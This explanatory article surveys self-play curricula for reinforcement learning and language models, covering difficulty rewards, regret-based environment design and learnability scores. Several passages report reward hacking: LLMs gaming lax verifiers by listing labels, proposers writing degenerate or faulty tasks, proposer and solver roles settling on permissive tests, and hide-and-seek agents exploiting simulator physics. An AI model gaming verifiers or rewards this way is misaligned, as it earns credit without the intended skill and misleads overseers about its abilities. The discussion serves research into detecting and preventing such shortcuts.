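# Self-generated difficulty curricula in self-play, and the shortcuts that undermine them

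## Self-play, curricula and shortcuts: the basic ideas

Self-play is a family of training methods in which an AI system supplies its own opponents or practice tasks. It began with board games, where a program improved by playing against copies of itself. Researchers now also apply it to large language models. A model writes programming puzzles, theorems or software bugs, tries to solve them, and trains on the results. This needs little human labour, and the tasks can get harder as the system improves. But the system can also earn reward for tasks that only look hard, or for answers that bypass the skill the designers wanted to train.

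The underlying method is reinforcement learning. A system attempts a task and receives a numerical score, called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the system's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This requires a way to score attempts, but no demonstrations of the right behaviour. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a widely used version for language models. An automatic checker, the *verifier*, gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to an incorrect one. The verifier might compare a final number with a known answer, run a program against tests, or check a formal proof. Ordinary RLVR still depends on people to write the problems.

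### Two ways to get a curriculum

A curriculum is a sequence of tasks that directs learning. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, use a board game to explain why one might want learners to generate their own curriculum. If one person places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible, the best solution is to line the edge of the grid, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. With a second player placing white stones, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia. They call a sequence of challenges that comes out of the learners' own interaction an *autocurriculum*.

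The older method is to train against an opponent. A system that plays past versions of itself always has an opponent of about the right strength, and that opponent gets stronger as the system improves. TD-Gammon learned backgammon this way in the 1990s, and AlphaZero later learned Go, chess and shogi. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) calls the result "a perfect curriculum". Leibo and colleagues are more cautious. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, training can cycle through the same strategies, and a learner that forgets how to beat its older versions may have to relearn it. Successful systems therefore tend to keep a varied pool of old opponents.

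But much of what people want from language models, such as proving theorems, involves no opponent. The other route is to have one role, the *proposer*, write tasks for another, the *solver*. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind that starts with no external training problems and uses a single model for both roles. Other papers call the proposer Alice, the challenger, the conjecturer or the bug injector. Part of the motivation is concern about the supply of training data. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) argue that developers are exhausting most of the high-quality human-written material.

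In one round of the loop, the proposer writes a task, often with a few earlier tasks in its prompt. An automatic check confirms that the task is well formed, for instance that a program runs without an error. The solver makes several attempts, and the verifier marks each one. The solver trains on those marks, and the proposer trains on its own reward.

The proposer's reward needs the most careful design. In Go, the rules are fixed and only the opponent changes, but a proposer changes the task itself, so the designers have to write a formula that defines which tasks are worth proposing.

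### Why difficulty matters

Most such formulas start from difficulty because of how the training algorithm calculates its updates. Many of these systems use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An earlier standard method trained a second model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same problem and uses their average reward as the estimate. Each answer's *advantage* is its reward minus this average, divided by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

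If a model gets four of eight attempts at a problem right, the average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer −1. The algorithm can then move towards the right answers and away from the wrong ones. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so the gradient (the signal the algorithm uses to change the parameters) is zero.

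Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated how the update depends on the number of correct answers in a group. If k of G answers are correct, the update is a contrast between the right and wrong answers, multiplied by √(k(G−k))/G. With eight attempts, the multiplier is 0.5 for an even split, 0.33 for a single success, and zero if the answers are all right or all wrong. A group is unanimous, and so contributes no gradient, with probability p^G + (1−p)^G, where p is the solver's true chance of success. With eight attempts, that probability is under 1% for a problem the solver gets right half the time and 66% for one it gets right 5% of the time.

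The waste is large on real problem sets. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems with recorded success rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. At eight attempts per problem, an expected 44% of groups give no gradient. Larger groups reduce this share only up to a point, because the model solved 11.2% of the problems in either all or none of its 64 recorded attempts. Similarly, *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model failed all 64 attempts on 147 of 2,000 competition problems.

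A fixed problem set also becomes less useful as training proceeds. In Bay and Yearick's simulated training run, the share of groups wasted because they were unanimous rose towards one as the learner mastered its problems. A trainer can discard these groups and draw replacements, but in that simulation this took 3.5 times as much sampling. A proposer that kept writing tasks of medium difficulty would avoid much of the extra sampling.

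### The difficulty reward

The *solve rate* s of a task is the fraction of the solver's attempts at it that succeed. A *difficulty reward* is a proposer reward that depends on nothing else. Zhao and colleagues use about the simplest one possible:

r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1.

With eight attempts it compares with the GRPO multiplier as follows.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Solve rate | GRPO multiplier | Difficulty reward |
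|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both columns are zero for tasks the solver always or never solves. The reward is highest when exactly one attempt succeeds, but the multiplier is highest when half of them do, so we can't tell from the gradient argument alone which solve rate a proposer should aim for.

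The proposer's reward takes little extra computation. The solver has to attempt the task and the verifier has to mark the attempts anyway, so the only added step is to subtract the solver's success rate from 1. No human rater or second model has to judge the task's quality. The reward also falls as the solver improves. A task earns 0.875 when the solver gets it right once in eight attempts, 0.25 when it gets it right six times in eight, and nothing when it never fails. The proposer therefore has to find harder tasks to keep earning reward, and no one has to write a schedule of increasing difficulty.

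Measuring difficulty by solve rate requires a verifier. Yu and colleagues point out that solve rates can calibrate difficulty in programming or mathematics, but that difficulty in creative writing has no such definition. The estimate is also noisy. A task with a true solve rate of 5% yields at least one success in about a third of eight-attempt groups, so its reward is either large or zero depending on luck. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) labelled problems as hard if a model solved them at most 10% of the time, and measured how well those labels reproduce. With 8 to 16 attempts per problem, repeated labellings agreed at only 0.63 to 0.73, where 1 would mean identical sets. They project that an agreement of 0.90 would take 242 attempts per problem.

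Noise at least partly averages out over many tasks. The gap between the reward's purpose and its formula is a more serious worry. Zhao and colleagues introduce the reward as a measure of how much the model should improve by training on a task, but the formula contains only the solve rate.

### Shortcuts

The term *shortcut* comes from work on image recognition and other supervised learning. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions. In their toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons. The training images always show stars in the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners, so the network can classify them by shape, as its designers intended, or by location. It learns location and ignores shape. As a result,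 it scores well on new images with the same layout but drops to random guessing when the shapes swap positions.

Geirhos and colleagues include reinforcement learning in the pattern, where it is usually called *reward hacking*. Their example is an algorithm that learned to pause Tetris to avoid losing. In self-play, a shortcut is any way for the proposer or solver to earn reward without the difficulty or skill that the task was meant to involve. Self-play makes the problem worse in one respect, because training a proposer on reward amounts to a search for opportunities for shortcuts, while an ordinary dataset contains them by accident.

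**The proposer can make problems artificially difficult.** In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied a proposer that writes theorems for a solver to prove. They argue that this kind of self-play stops improving over long runs because the proposer drifts towards artificially complex problems that don't help the solver. In programming, a proposer can get a similar effect by wrapping an old program in a function that leaves its output unchanged. Such a *degenerate task* passes the checks and earns the reward but has little training value. Faulty questions can also earn the reward, since a solver will often fail a question whose official answer is wrong. *Search Self-play* (2025), a method for training search agents, therefore requires that the solver can reach the answer when given retrieved documents.

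**The solver avoids the intended skill.** In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for the rule that separates them. A proper answer would be that a train is eastbound if it carries a red car. Some RLVR-trained models instead listed the label of each train (train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound, and so on). A verifier that checks only whether the labels are correct accepts this list. To catch this, the researchers renamed the trains and cars but kept their colours and other attributes, so that only a real rule would still give the correct labels.

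Helff and colleagues found 40 such shortcuts across all the models in the ten easier levels of the test and 458 in the ten harder ones, which is a concern for curricula of ever harder tasks. The models without RLVR training produced none. They also trained two copies of one model that differed only in the verifier. With the lax verifier, a gap opened between the reward the model earned and the reward it would have earned under renaming, while the gap stayed near zero with the strict one. These results come from one family of logic puzzles, but the controlled comparison is fairly strong evidence that the verifier caused the behaviour. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning can also amplify hacks that a model picked up in earlier fine-tuning.

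**Both roles settle on a convention.** This can happen when the system also produces its own checks. *Sci-CoE* (2026) considers a model that writes both solutions to science problems and the tests for them, and is rewarded whenever a solution and a test agree. A test that checks only the answer's format would pass nearly everything, so both roles would earn close to the maximum while the solver learned no science. The paper argues that the reward permits this, and its proposed method is designed to prevent it. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) describe the wider pattern as a self-confirming loop, in which errors in the answers tend to match errors in the evaluation because the same parameters produce both. Neither role needs to outperform the other, so the problem will not show up as a falling solve rate.

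### Difficulty, teaching value and the target skill

A difficulty reward measures how hard a task is for the current solver. It does not measure how much the solver learns from training on the task, or whether that learning improves the *target skill*, the ability the designers want. The designers have to measure the target skill on tasks the system did not make.

Suppose the designers want a solver that is good at algebra. One task asks for the positive whole number x with x² + x = 156. The solver gets it right in two of eight attempts, the two in which it factors the equation properly. Another task shows a program that scrambles a long string and returns a number from 1 to 4, and asks for the output. The solver cannot follow the scrambling, so it guesses, and is also right in two of eight attempts. Both tasks therefore have a solve rate of 0.25, a proposer reward of 0.75 and a GRPO multiplier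 of 0.43. Training on the equation makes factoring more likely, which helps with other equations, while training on the scrambler makes two lucky guesses more likely. A long multiplication could also have the same solve rate, and practice on it might well improve the solver's multiplication while adding very little algebra. *CompassPlay* (2026) points out that a reward based only on success rate cannot distinguish such tasks, and some designers therefore reward the proposer for estimated learning progress instead.

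There is evidence that equally hard problems can differ in how much they teach a model, although researchers dispute by how much. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, studied maths problems that a model at first solved less than 10% of the time. Their smallest model improved steadily on 25.6% of these problems during training. On another 30.2%, it occasionally answered correctly, which provided some gradient, but its success rate was still below 10% at the end. Fixing the training mix at one correct answer in every eight did not close the gap between the two groups. Correct answers in the second group often rested on incoherent reasoning, which would explain why reinforcing them did so little.

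Chakma and colleagues reran the experiment on the same small model and found that "unlearnable" was too strong. The difference in learning speed remained in their reanalysis, but the problems labelled unlearnable did improve, at roughly a third of the rate of the learnable ones. The number of problems with that label ranged from 74 to 228, depending on how the training runs were combined. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) summarises work with similar findings. Problems with equal success rates before RLVR can have different success rates after it, and the differences appear again in a separate sample of answers.

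A model can learn something useful in training, such as to stop hesitating and commit to an answer, without learning the target skill. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with the models they started from, on physics and maths problems with a cap on answer length. Under tight caps, 82% of the change in score came from whether the model finished its answer before reaching the cap. In all sixteen cases where the starting model already had room to finish, training made its physics answers more reliable. Problems that only the trained model could solve added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test set. These models trained mainly on maths, and on problems they had not written themselves, so the figures do not carry over directly to self-play. Yang also did a small training run on physics problems with an 8-billion-parameter model. The whole gain on new problems came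 from finishing more often, and the accuracy of finished answers stayed flat.

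## Agents that set goals and build mazes for other agents

One way to rule out impossible tasks is to make the proposer carry out each task before the solver tries it. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues trained agents this way in simulated worlds in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2017), well before language models began to write their own exercises. They called the proposer Alice and the solver Bob.

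### Alice acts, then Bob repeats or undoes it

Alice and Bob are separate policies (functions that choose an agent's next action) that take turns controlling the same body. Alice acts until she outputs a stop action. In the *repeat* version of the game, the world then resets and Bob has to reach the state in which Alice stopped. In the *reverse* version, the world doesn't reset and Bob has to return it to its starting state. For example, if Alice walks through a maze and opens a door in the reverse version, Bob has to close the door and walk back. Alice's actions define the task, so nobody has to write a list of goals.

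The rewards depend on time:

R_B = −γ t_B

R_A = γ max(0, t_B − t_A)

Here t_A is the number of steps Alice took before stopping, t_B is the number Bob needed, and γ is a constant that scales these rewards to match others in training. An episode lasts at most t_max steps. If Bob runs out of time, t_B is t_max − t_A.

Alice gets no reward when Bob is at least as fast, so Alice has to find tasks that slow Bob down. When Bob fails, Alice's reward is γ(t_max − 2t_A), or zero if that is negative, so among the tasks Bob can't yet do, the ones Alice finishes fastest give the most reward. In the maze experiments, where episodes are limited to 80 steps, a task that Bob fails gives Alice 60γ if Alice does it in 10 steps, 20γ if it takes 30, and nothing if it takes 40 or more. Sukhbaatar and colleagues conclude that Alice's best strategy is to find the simplest tasks that Bob cannot complete, which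 should be only just beyond Bob's current ability.

They also argue that if neither player can do better while the other stays the same, Bob must know the fastest route between any two states. The argument assumes a world with finitely many states, no randomness, and either a reset or perfectly reversible moves. Alice must be earning zero, because a positive reward would mean that Bob is slower than Alice on some task and could improve by taking a faster route. If Bob were slow on a task that Alice never sets, she could set it by taking the fastest route and earn a positive reward, which contradicts the assumption that she can't do better.

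In practice, the researchers used the game as extra training for a separate target task. They ran five experiments:

- **A hallway with 25 positions.** An Alice that moved at random helped Bob at first and later held Bob back, because Bob never saw a long trip. A trained Alice did about as well as a standard bonus for visiting new states.
- **A maze with a light switch and a locked door.** Alice began by touching no objects, then set tasks with one, two and finally three. Bob learned the target task much faster than an agent that trained on it alone.
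- **A car that has to rock its way out of a valley.** The method matched two leading exploration methods of the time, while ordinary training on the target task failed completely.
- **A swimming worm that collects apples and avoids bombs.** The worm earned reward earlier than with those two methods, but ended at about the same level as the better one.
- **Building soldiers in the strategy game StarCraft.** Bob learned faster than with an exploration bonus and finished higher.

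The comparisons count only attempts at the target task and leave out the games with Alice. They therefore show that self-play reduces the amount of rewarded practice needed, but not that it reduces total computation.

The game helped less when it taught Bob behavior that conflicted with the target task. In the maze, the target task required Bob to turn on the light. If reverse games usually began with the light off, Bob learned to leave it off, and most of the game's advantage disappeared.

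Sukhbaatar and colleagues also noted that Alice's tasks can lack variety. Alice maximises average reward, which favours setting the highest-reward task repeatedly. In theory, Bob masters that task and Alice has to move on, but neural networks change in small steps, so the pair can get stuck. In the worm experiment, Alice mostly taught Bob to swim in one direction. The researchers suggested training several Alices and penalising them for behaving alike.

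They describe another problem with the reverse game, which arises in worlds where going back takes much longer than going out. For example, a slope might take Alice three steps to slide down but take anyone at least thirty to climb. Even a perfect Bob would be slower than Alice, so she could keep earning reward from the slope forever, even after Bob had nothing left to learn from it. The task would be degenerate even though Alice had carried it out in full. The repeat version avoids this problem but needs a world that can be reset.

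At about the same time, Florensa, Held and colleagues developed an alternative called Goal GAN, which trains a generative model to output goals that the agent reaches sometimes but not always. They also argued that the game between Alice and Bob was inherently unstable. Sukhbaatar and colleagues replied that this argument depended on a sudden jump in Bob's ability, which they considered unlikely in practice.

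### Asymmetric self-play with a robot arm

In 2017, Bob practised most target tasks directly as well as playing against Alice. In *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (2021), Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI trained Bob on Alice's goals alone. Alice controls a simulated robot arm and rearranges objects on a table for a fixed number of steps. The objects then return to their starting places, and Bob has to reproduce Alice's final arrangement. The team preferred this to generative models such as Goal GAN, which can output unrealistic goals and have trouble with high-dimensional ones. Alice's goals are at least possible, because she has already produced each arrangement herself.

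A goal can be possible to reach and still be useless, so the researchers wrote several checks by hand. The episode ends if Alice has moved nothing, because Bob could then succeed without acting, or if an object has fallen off the table. If an object is outside the area that the arm can reach and the camera can see, the goal remains valid, but Alice loses 3 points. Otherwise, Alice gets 1 point for a valid goal and 5 more if Bob fails.

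Even with the penalty, Alice earns 3 points for an out-of-area goal that Bob fails, compared with 6 for a goal inside the area that he fails and 1 for one that he solves. If Alice could no longer beat Bob fairly, moving objects out of view would still earn more than setting goals he can solve. Alice's reward also no longer depends on time, but the researchers found that it gave very similar results to the 2017 formula.

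Besides pushing blocks around, Alice learned to lift several at once, and to build a tower and keep it balanced with a joint of the arm. Bob solved the goals set by later versions of Alice less often, but kept improving on goals set by earlier versions.

Bob would probably not have found the tower trick alone. Each goal comes with a recording of how Alice reached it, and Bob trains both to earn reward and to imitate that recording. The researchers use only recordings of goals that Bob failed, because Alice may have reached a state by accident or by a clumsy route. They also limit how far one round of imitation can change Bob's policy. Without imitation, Bob failed every held-out test task. So goals of the right difficulty were not enough here, and Bob also needed Alice's demonstrations, which a proposer that only described goals could not have supplied.

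In the first tests, Bob had to push, flip, lift and stack one or two blocks into given positions. He learned all four skills without training on the test goals. The researchers also trained comparison agents directly on these tasks, some with hand-designed curricula that gradually increased the distance to the goal or the share of lifting and stacking. Even the agent with every hand-designed aid failed to learn to lift or stack. This result doesn't isolate the value of Alice's curriculum, because the comparison agents had no Alice to imitate and Bob also failed without imitation.

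In a larger run with up to ten varied objects, Bob learned to set a table and solve simple puzzles with objects it had not seen in training. It still struggled to stack more than three blocks, catch rolling balls and assemble a wooden rainbow. All of this was in simulation. In *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation*, Jansonnie, Wu and colleagues (2024) later used the game to train reusable movement skills. They froze these skills, trained a new controller to combine them for each task, and transferred the result to a real robot.

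### Impossible mazes and regret

Alice can set goals only in the world as it is. A proposer that edits the world can create new mazes and terrains, but it no longer has to solve what it builds. The usual name for this problem, *unsupervised environment design*, comes from *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020). The developer supplies a world with free parameters, such as the positions of walls, start and goal, and an algorithm chooses the values to train on. Each combination of values is called a *level*.

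The simplest algorithm, domain randomisation, picks settings at random. Random walls rarely form anything like a maze, and the levels do not adapt to the agent. Another option is to train an adversary whose reward is the negative of the agent's score. The adversary can easily maximise its reward by walling off the goal, but the agent then scores zero whatever it does, so it learns nothing.

Dennis and colleagues replaced failure with *regret*, the difference between the score an agent gets and the best score possible on that level. The best score is usually unknown, so their method, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent. The agent they want to train is the *protagonist*, and the second is the *antagonist*. Both attempt each level several times, and the estimate is:

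regret ≈ antagonist's best return − protagonist's average return

The return is the total score for an attempt. The adversary and the antagonist train to increase regret, and the protagonist trains to reduce it.

Suppose an agent scores 0 for failing to reach the goal, and 1 minus 0.01 per step for reaching it. The protagonist and the antagonist each get four attempts at each of three mazes. The goal is walled off in the impossible maze and five steps ahead in the trivial one. The useful maze requires a 20-step detour, which the antagonist has learned and the protagonist manages once in four attempts.

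| Maze | Antagonist's best return | Protagonist's average return | Adversary's reward for failure | Adversary's reward for regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trivial | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.95 | 0 |
| Useful | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.60 |

An adversary that is rewarded when the agent fails does best by building impossible mazes. If its reward is instead regret, the gap between the best possible score and the agent's score, it gets nothing for impossible or trivial mazes and is rewarded only for mazes that can be solved but that the agent hasn't yet mastered.

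Regret is also higher when the antagonist's solution is shorter. If the protagonist always fails, a maze that the antagonist solves in 20 steps gives a regret of 0.80, while one that takes 60 steps gives 0.40. As with the original Alice, the adversary gets the most reward for the easiest task that the learner can't do. Once the protagonist masters that task, the adversary has to build something harder. Dennis and colleagues proved that if the game reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist jointly make their best response, the protagonist's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret, but they note that such training may not converge.

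The researchers trained agents in small grid worlds and tested them on mazes designed by people. PAIRED agents solved the Labyrinth maze in 40% of attempts and the Maze test in 18%. Agents trained against the failure-seeking adversary solved Labyrinth in 10% of attempts and never solved Maze, and agents trained on random levels never solved either. In a separate experiment, an adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. When the researchers removed the limits on the adversary's strength, the failure-seeking version drove the robot's score to zero and kept it there, while PAIRED's version left the task solvable.

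However, PAIRED's regret estimate is only as good as the antagonist. If both agents fail a solvable maze, the estimated regret is zero, the same as for an impossible maze, so the adversary gets no signal to distinguish them. The estimate can also be too high, because it compares the antagonist's best attempt with the other agent's average. Two equally skilled agents that each solve the 20-step maze half the time would usually produce an estimated regret of 0.40.

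### What practical regret estimates measure

Later methods dropped the learned adversary. Prioritised Level Replay (PLR) generates random levels, scores them and replays the high-scoring ones. ACCEL also makes small edits to those levels. Both normally estimate regret without a second agent, using the agent's own value network, which predicts future return from what the agent currently sees. One estimate, MaxMC, takes the agent's best return so far on a level and subtracts the network's predictions. Another, positive value loss, averages how much better the agent did than the network predicted and ignores the cases where it did worse.

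In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested which levels these estimates favor. They collected 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task, spread evenly from never solved to always solved, and compared each level's estimates with its solve rate. MaxMC did not correlate with intermediate difficulty and correlated only slightly with the solve rate itself. Positive value loss did a little better, but was so noisy that it often prioritized levels the agent had already mastered.

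As a result, the agent mostly practiced on levels it could already solve, although the methods were meant to keep it at the edge of its ability. Averaged over training, it solved the levels stored by PLR 84% to 85% of the time and those stored by ACCEL 94% to 97% of the time.

Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value network causes the problem. The robot sees only its surroundings, so the network has little basis for predicting how a level will go. In the maze example, suppose the network predicts a return of about 0.60 everywhere. The trivial maze, with a best return of 0.95, gets a MaxMC score of 0.35, while the useful maze, with a best return of 0.80, gets 0.20. The trivial maze therefore gets priority, although the robot has already mastered it and its true regret is zero.

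Their alternative scores a level by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's solve rate, without using the value network. They call this score *learnability*, following earlier work by Tzannetos and colleagues. Here p is the chance of a successful attempt to learn from, and 1 − p is the room left for improvement. The score equals the variance of a pass-or-fail outcome. It is also the square of the GRPO multiplier that Bay and Yearick derived, so both peak at p = 0.5, where the score is 0.25. In the example, the impossible and trivial mazes score 0 and the useful one scores 0.19.

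The resulting method, Sampling For Learnability (SFL), has no trained proposer. It generates thousands of random levels, lets the current agent attempt each one, and uses p(1 − p) as a data gate, keeping only the levels that score highest. The agent trains on these for a while before the search repeats. Because no part of the system learns to produce high-scoring levels, SFL removes much of the pressure towards shortcuts, such as levels that score well but teach nothing. However, SFL needs extra simulation, and random generation may rarely produce a usable level when the space of levels is vast.

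The levels that SFL kept had an average solve rate of 0.59. Their average score was 0.22, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for PLR and ACCEL. To test the trained robots, Rutherford and colleagues sampled 10,000 solvable levels and compared each method on the levels where it did worst. In single-robot navigation, all methods had similar averages, but SFL was clearly better on the worst levels. SFL also did best with several robots and in two grid worlds.

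Only one competitor matched SFL on single-robot navigation. It scored levels by 1 − p and drew only from levels known to be solvable, which makes its score close to true regret. The same score without the solvability check did poorly because it selected impossible levels. Regret seems to be a sound target here when it can be computed.

The researchers also tried other scores that were zero for levels the agent always or never solved. Scoring all other levels equally still beat the older methods on robot navigation and one grid world, though by less than SFL did, so a good part of the gain comes from discarding levels at the two extremes. A score that rises as the solve rate falls, like the difficulty reward that Zhao and colleagues later used for language models, matched p(1 − p) on navigation but did poorly in the grid world. Moving the score's peak from p = 0.5 to p = 0.6 gave the best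 navigation result. These results support choosing levels of intermediate difficulty, but they don't show that a solve rate of 0.5 is best.

### Later tests of p(1 − p)

Other researchers soon adopted the score. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) applies it to language models, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses it instead of the regret estimates to select levels. The score works better in some settings than in others.

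*Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026) found that SFL performed best in Kinetix, a large family of simulated physics puzzles. With the default settings, though, the agent stopped improving despite further computation. Running many more training environments in parallel kept it improving for much longer. Searching through more candidate levels did not help by itself, so the choice of levels was not the main obstacle.

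In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) also used Kinetix and studied the learner. On the most complex puzzles, PLR's regret estimate stayed high for levels with a low solve rate and low learnability. This is the opposite of the error in *No Regrets*, where the estimates favoured mastered levels. Meanwhile, the network's parameters kept growing and its value predictions became worse at ranking outcomes. Limiting parameter size and changing how the network predicts value improved results for PLR, ACCEL and SFL without changing how they choose levels. A learner can thus stall on suitable tasks because its own training has degraded, which the solve rate alone won't show.

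The least favourable evidence comes from *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026), which compared 14 curricula on five simulated four-legged robots. In each of two pairs of methods, the only difference was the score, with one method using positive value loss and the other p(1 − p). One pair drew new levels at random from the full range of terrain, while the other started from easy terrain and edited it. The table shows the percentage of successful walks on kinds of terrain that no method trained on.

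| Robot | Random levels, regret estimate | Random levels, p(1 − p) | Edited levels, regret estimate | Edited levels, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | 55.1 | 55.9 | 59.0 | 54.8 |
| Go1 | 38.3 | 40.5 | 42.2 | 41.4 |
| Go2 | 24.1 | 24.8 | 25.8 | 22.8 |
| Barkour | 37.0 | 45.2 | 41.6 | 37.2 |
| Spot | 10.2 | 15.4 | 13.8 | 14.7 |

With random levels, p(1 − p) did better on all five robots, though clearly only on Barkour and Spot. With edited levels, it did worse on four. A plausible reason is that random terrain contains many levels that are far too hard, so a filter for intermediate difficulty has more to remove. The random-level version also differs from the original SFL, which rebuilds its store of levels from scratch at regular intervals.

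PAIRED did worse. It was among the leading methods in only one of 20 comparisons, on a robot where all the methods nearly tied, and it needed twice as much simulation. The most consistent method, among the leaders in 13 comparisons, was a hand-designed rule from robotics practice. It makes a robot's terrain one notch harder when at least half the attempts succeed, and easier when the robot covers less than half the distance it should. Training on easy terrain with no scoring gave 61.6% success on Go1's moderately difficult random levels, compared with 45.1% for p(1 − p) scoring on random levels. Gilewicz and colleagues tested only one learning algorithm at a fixed budget, but their results are a good reason to compare an adaptive curriculum with an easy-start baseline before crediting it.

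Regret and p(1 − p) can also both be misleading when outcomes depend on chance. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) describes *regret stagnation*, in which randomness or hidden information keeps regret high although the agent has nothing more to learn. For example, a maze might have two identical doors, one leading to the goal and the other ending the attempt. The agent can only guess, while an agent that knew the answer would always succeed, so regret never falls. The solve rate also stays at one half, which gives the maze the highest possible p(1 − p) score. Rutherford and colleagues restrict their method to deterministic worlds with pass-or-fail outcomes, but hidden information can cause the same problem there.

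A different error arises when a trainer predicts solve rates to avoid measuring them. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) analyses a predictor that sees only some features of a question. It outputs μ, the average solve rate of all questions with those features. The formula gives μ(1 − μ), which exceeds the true average of p(1 − p) by the variance of the solve rates within the group. If the model always solves half of the questions in a group and never solves the other half, the predictor outputs 0.5 and the group gets the top score of 0.25, although the true average is zero.

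## Opponents as the curriculum: hide-and-seek, Go and language games

Competition can produce a curriculum without a proposer, because each improvement by one player gives the other a harder problem. In a *zero-sum* game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the fixed rules prevent either player from earning reward by setting an impossible task. A system that plays copies of itself wins about half its games however strong it gets, and the GRPO multiplier and p(1 − p) both peak at a success rate of one half. But the win rate then does not measure the system's progress, and the system learns to beat only opponents that play as it does.

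### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019) trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. One to three hiders and one to three seekers share an area with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

An episode lasts 240 time steps. For the first 40%, the seekers cannot move and nobody earns reward. At each later step, the hiders get +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker sees any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. Agents also lose 10 points for straying too far outside the play area. They get no reward for touching objects, but six strategies appeared in turn:

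1. Seekers chased and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million episodes, hiders built shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them.
3. After another 75 million, seekers moved ramps up to the shelters and jumped in.
4. Ten million episodes later, hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the area and locked them there before building.
5. After 380 million episodes in total, seekers took a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the shelter. The researchers call this *box surfing*.
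6. Hiders locked all the boxes before building.

Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end with the fourth strategy. The sequence also depended on varied worlds. When they removed the walls and fixed the team sizes, boxes and starting positions, only two stages appeared. The curriculum therefore came partly from the opponents and partly from the designers' randomisation.

Box surfing works because the simulator lets an agent push itself along even when it isn't touching the ground. If the agent is standing on a box and gripping it, the box moves too. This is a legal way to win, since the simulator allows it and the reward depends only on who sees whom. It is still a shortcut by the researchers' standard, because they wanted skills relevant to the physical world, where surfing would fail. Unlike a degenerate task, surfing did push the hiders to learn something new, but they were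 learning to defend against a move that no real seeker could make. The researchers list it among several exploits, along with hiders that fled the play area behind boxes they carried as shields.

Agents can also bypass the intended skill without exploiting the physics. In another version of the game, seekers earned reward by collecting food and hiders lost the same amount. The researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food, but they used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes.

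To find out what the agents had learned, the researchers retrained them on five new tasks in the same simulator and compared them with agents trained from scratch and agents previously trained with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both groups on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the bonus-trained agents at counting boxes that had moved out of sight. When building a shelter around a cylinder, they reached the same final score as agents trained from scratch but learned slightly more slowly, even though hiders had spent most of their training building shelters.

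Baker and colleagues also tested agents from each of the six stages. Scores on the lock-and-return task rose from stage to stage and ended 20% higher. On the two building tasks, agents from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as later ones, so the sequence of strategies was poor evidence of general building skill. The researchers suspect that the agents' skills were too closely tied to the original game to reuse.

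### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

Go has exact rules and no physics to exploit. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. A neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search, measured in *visits* per move, then looks ahead. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but had no access to its parameters.

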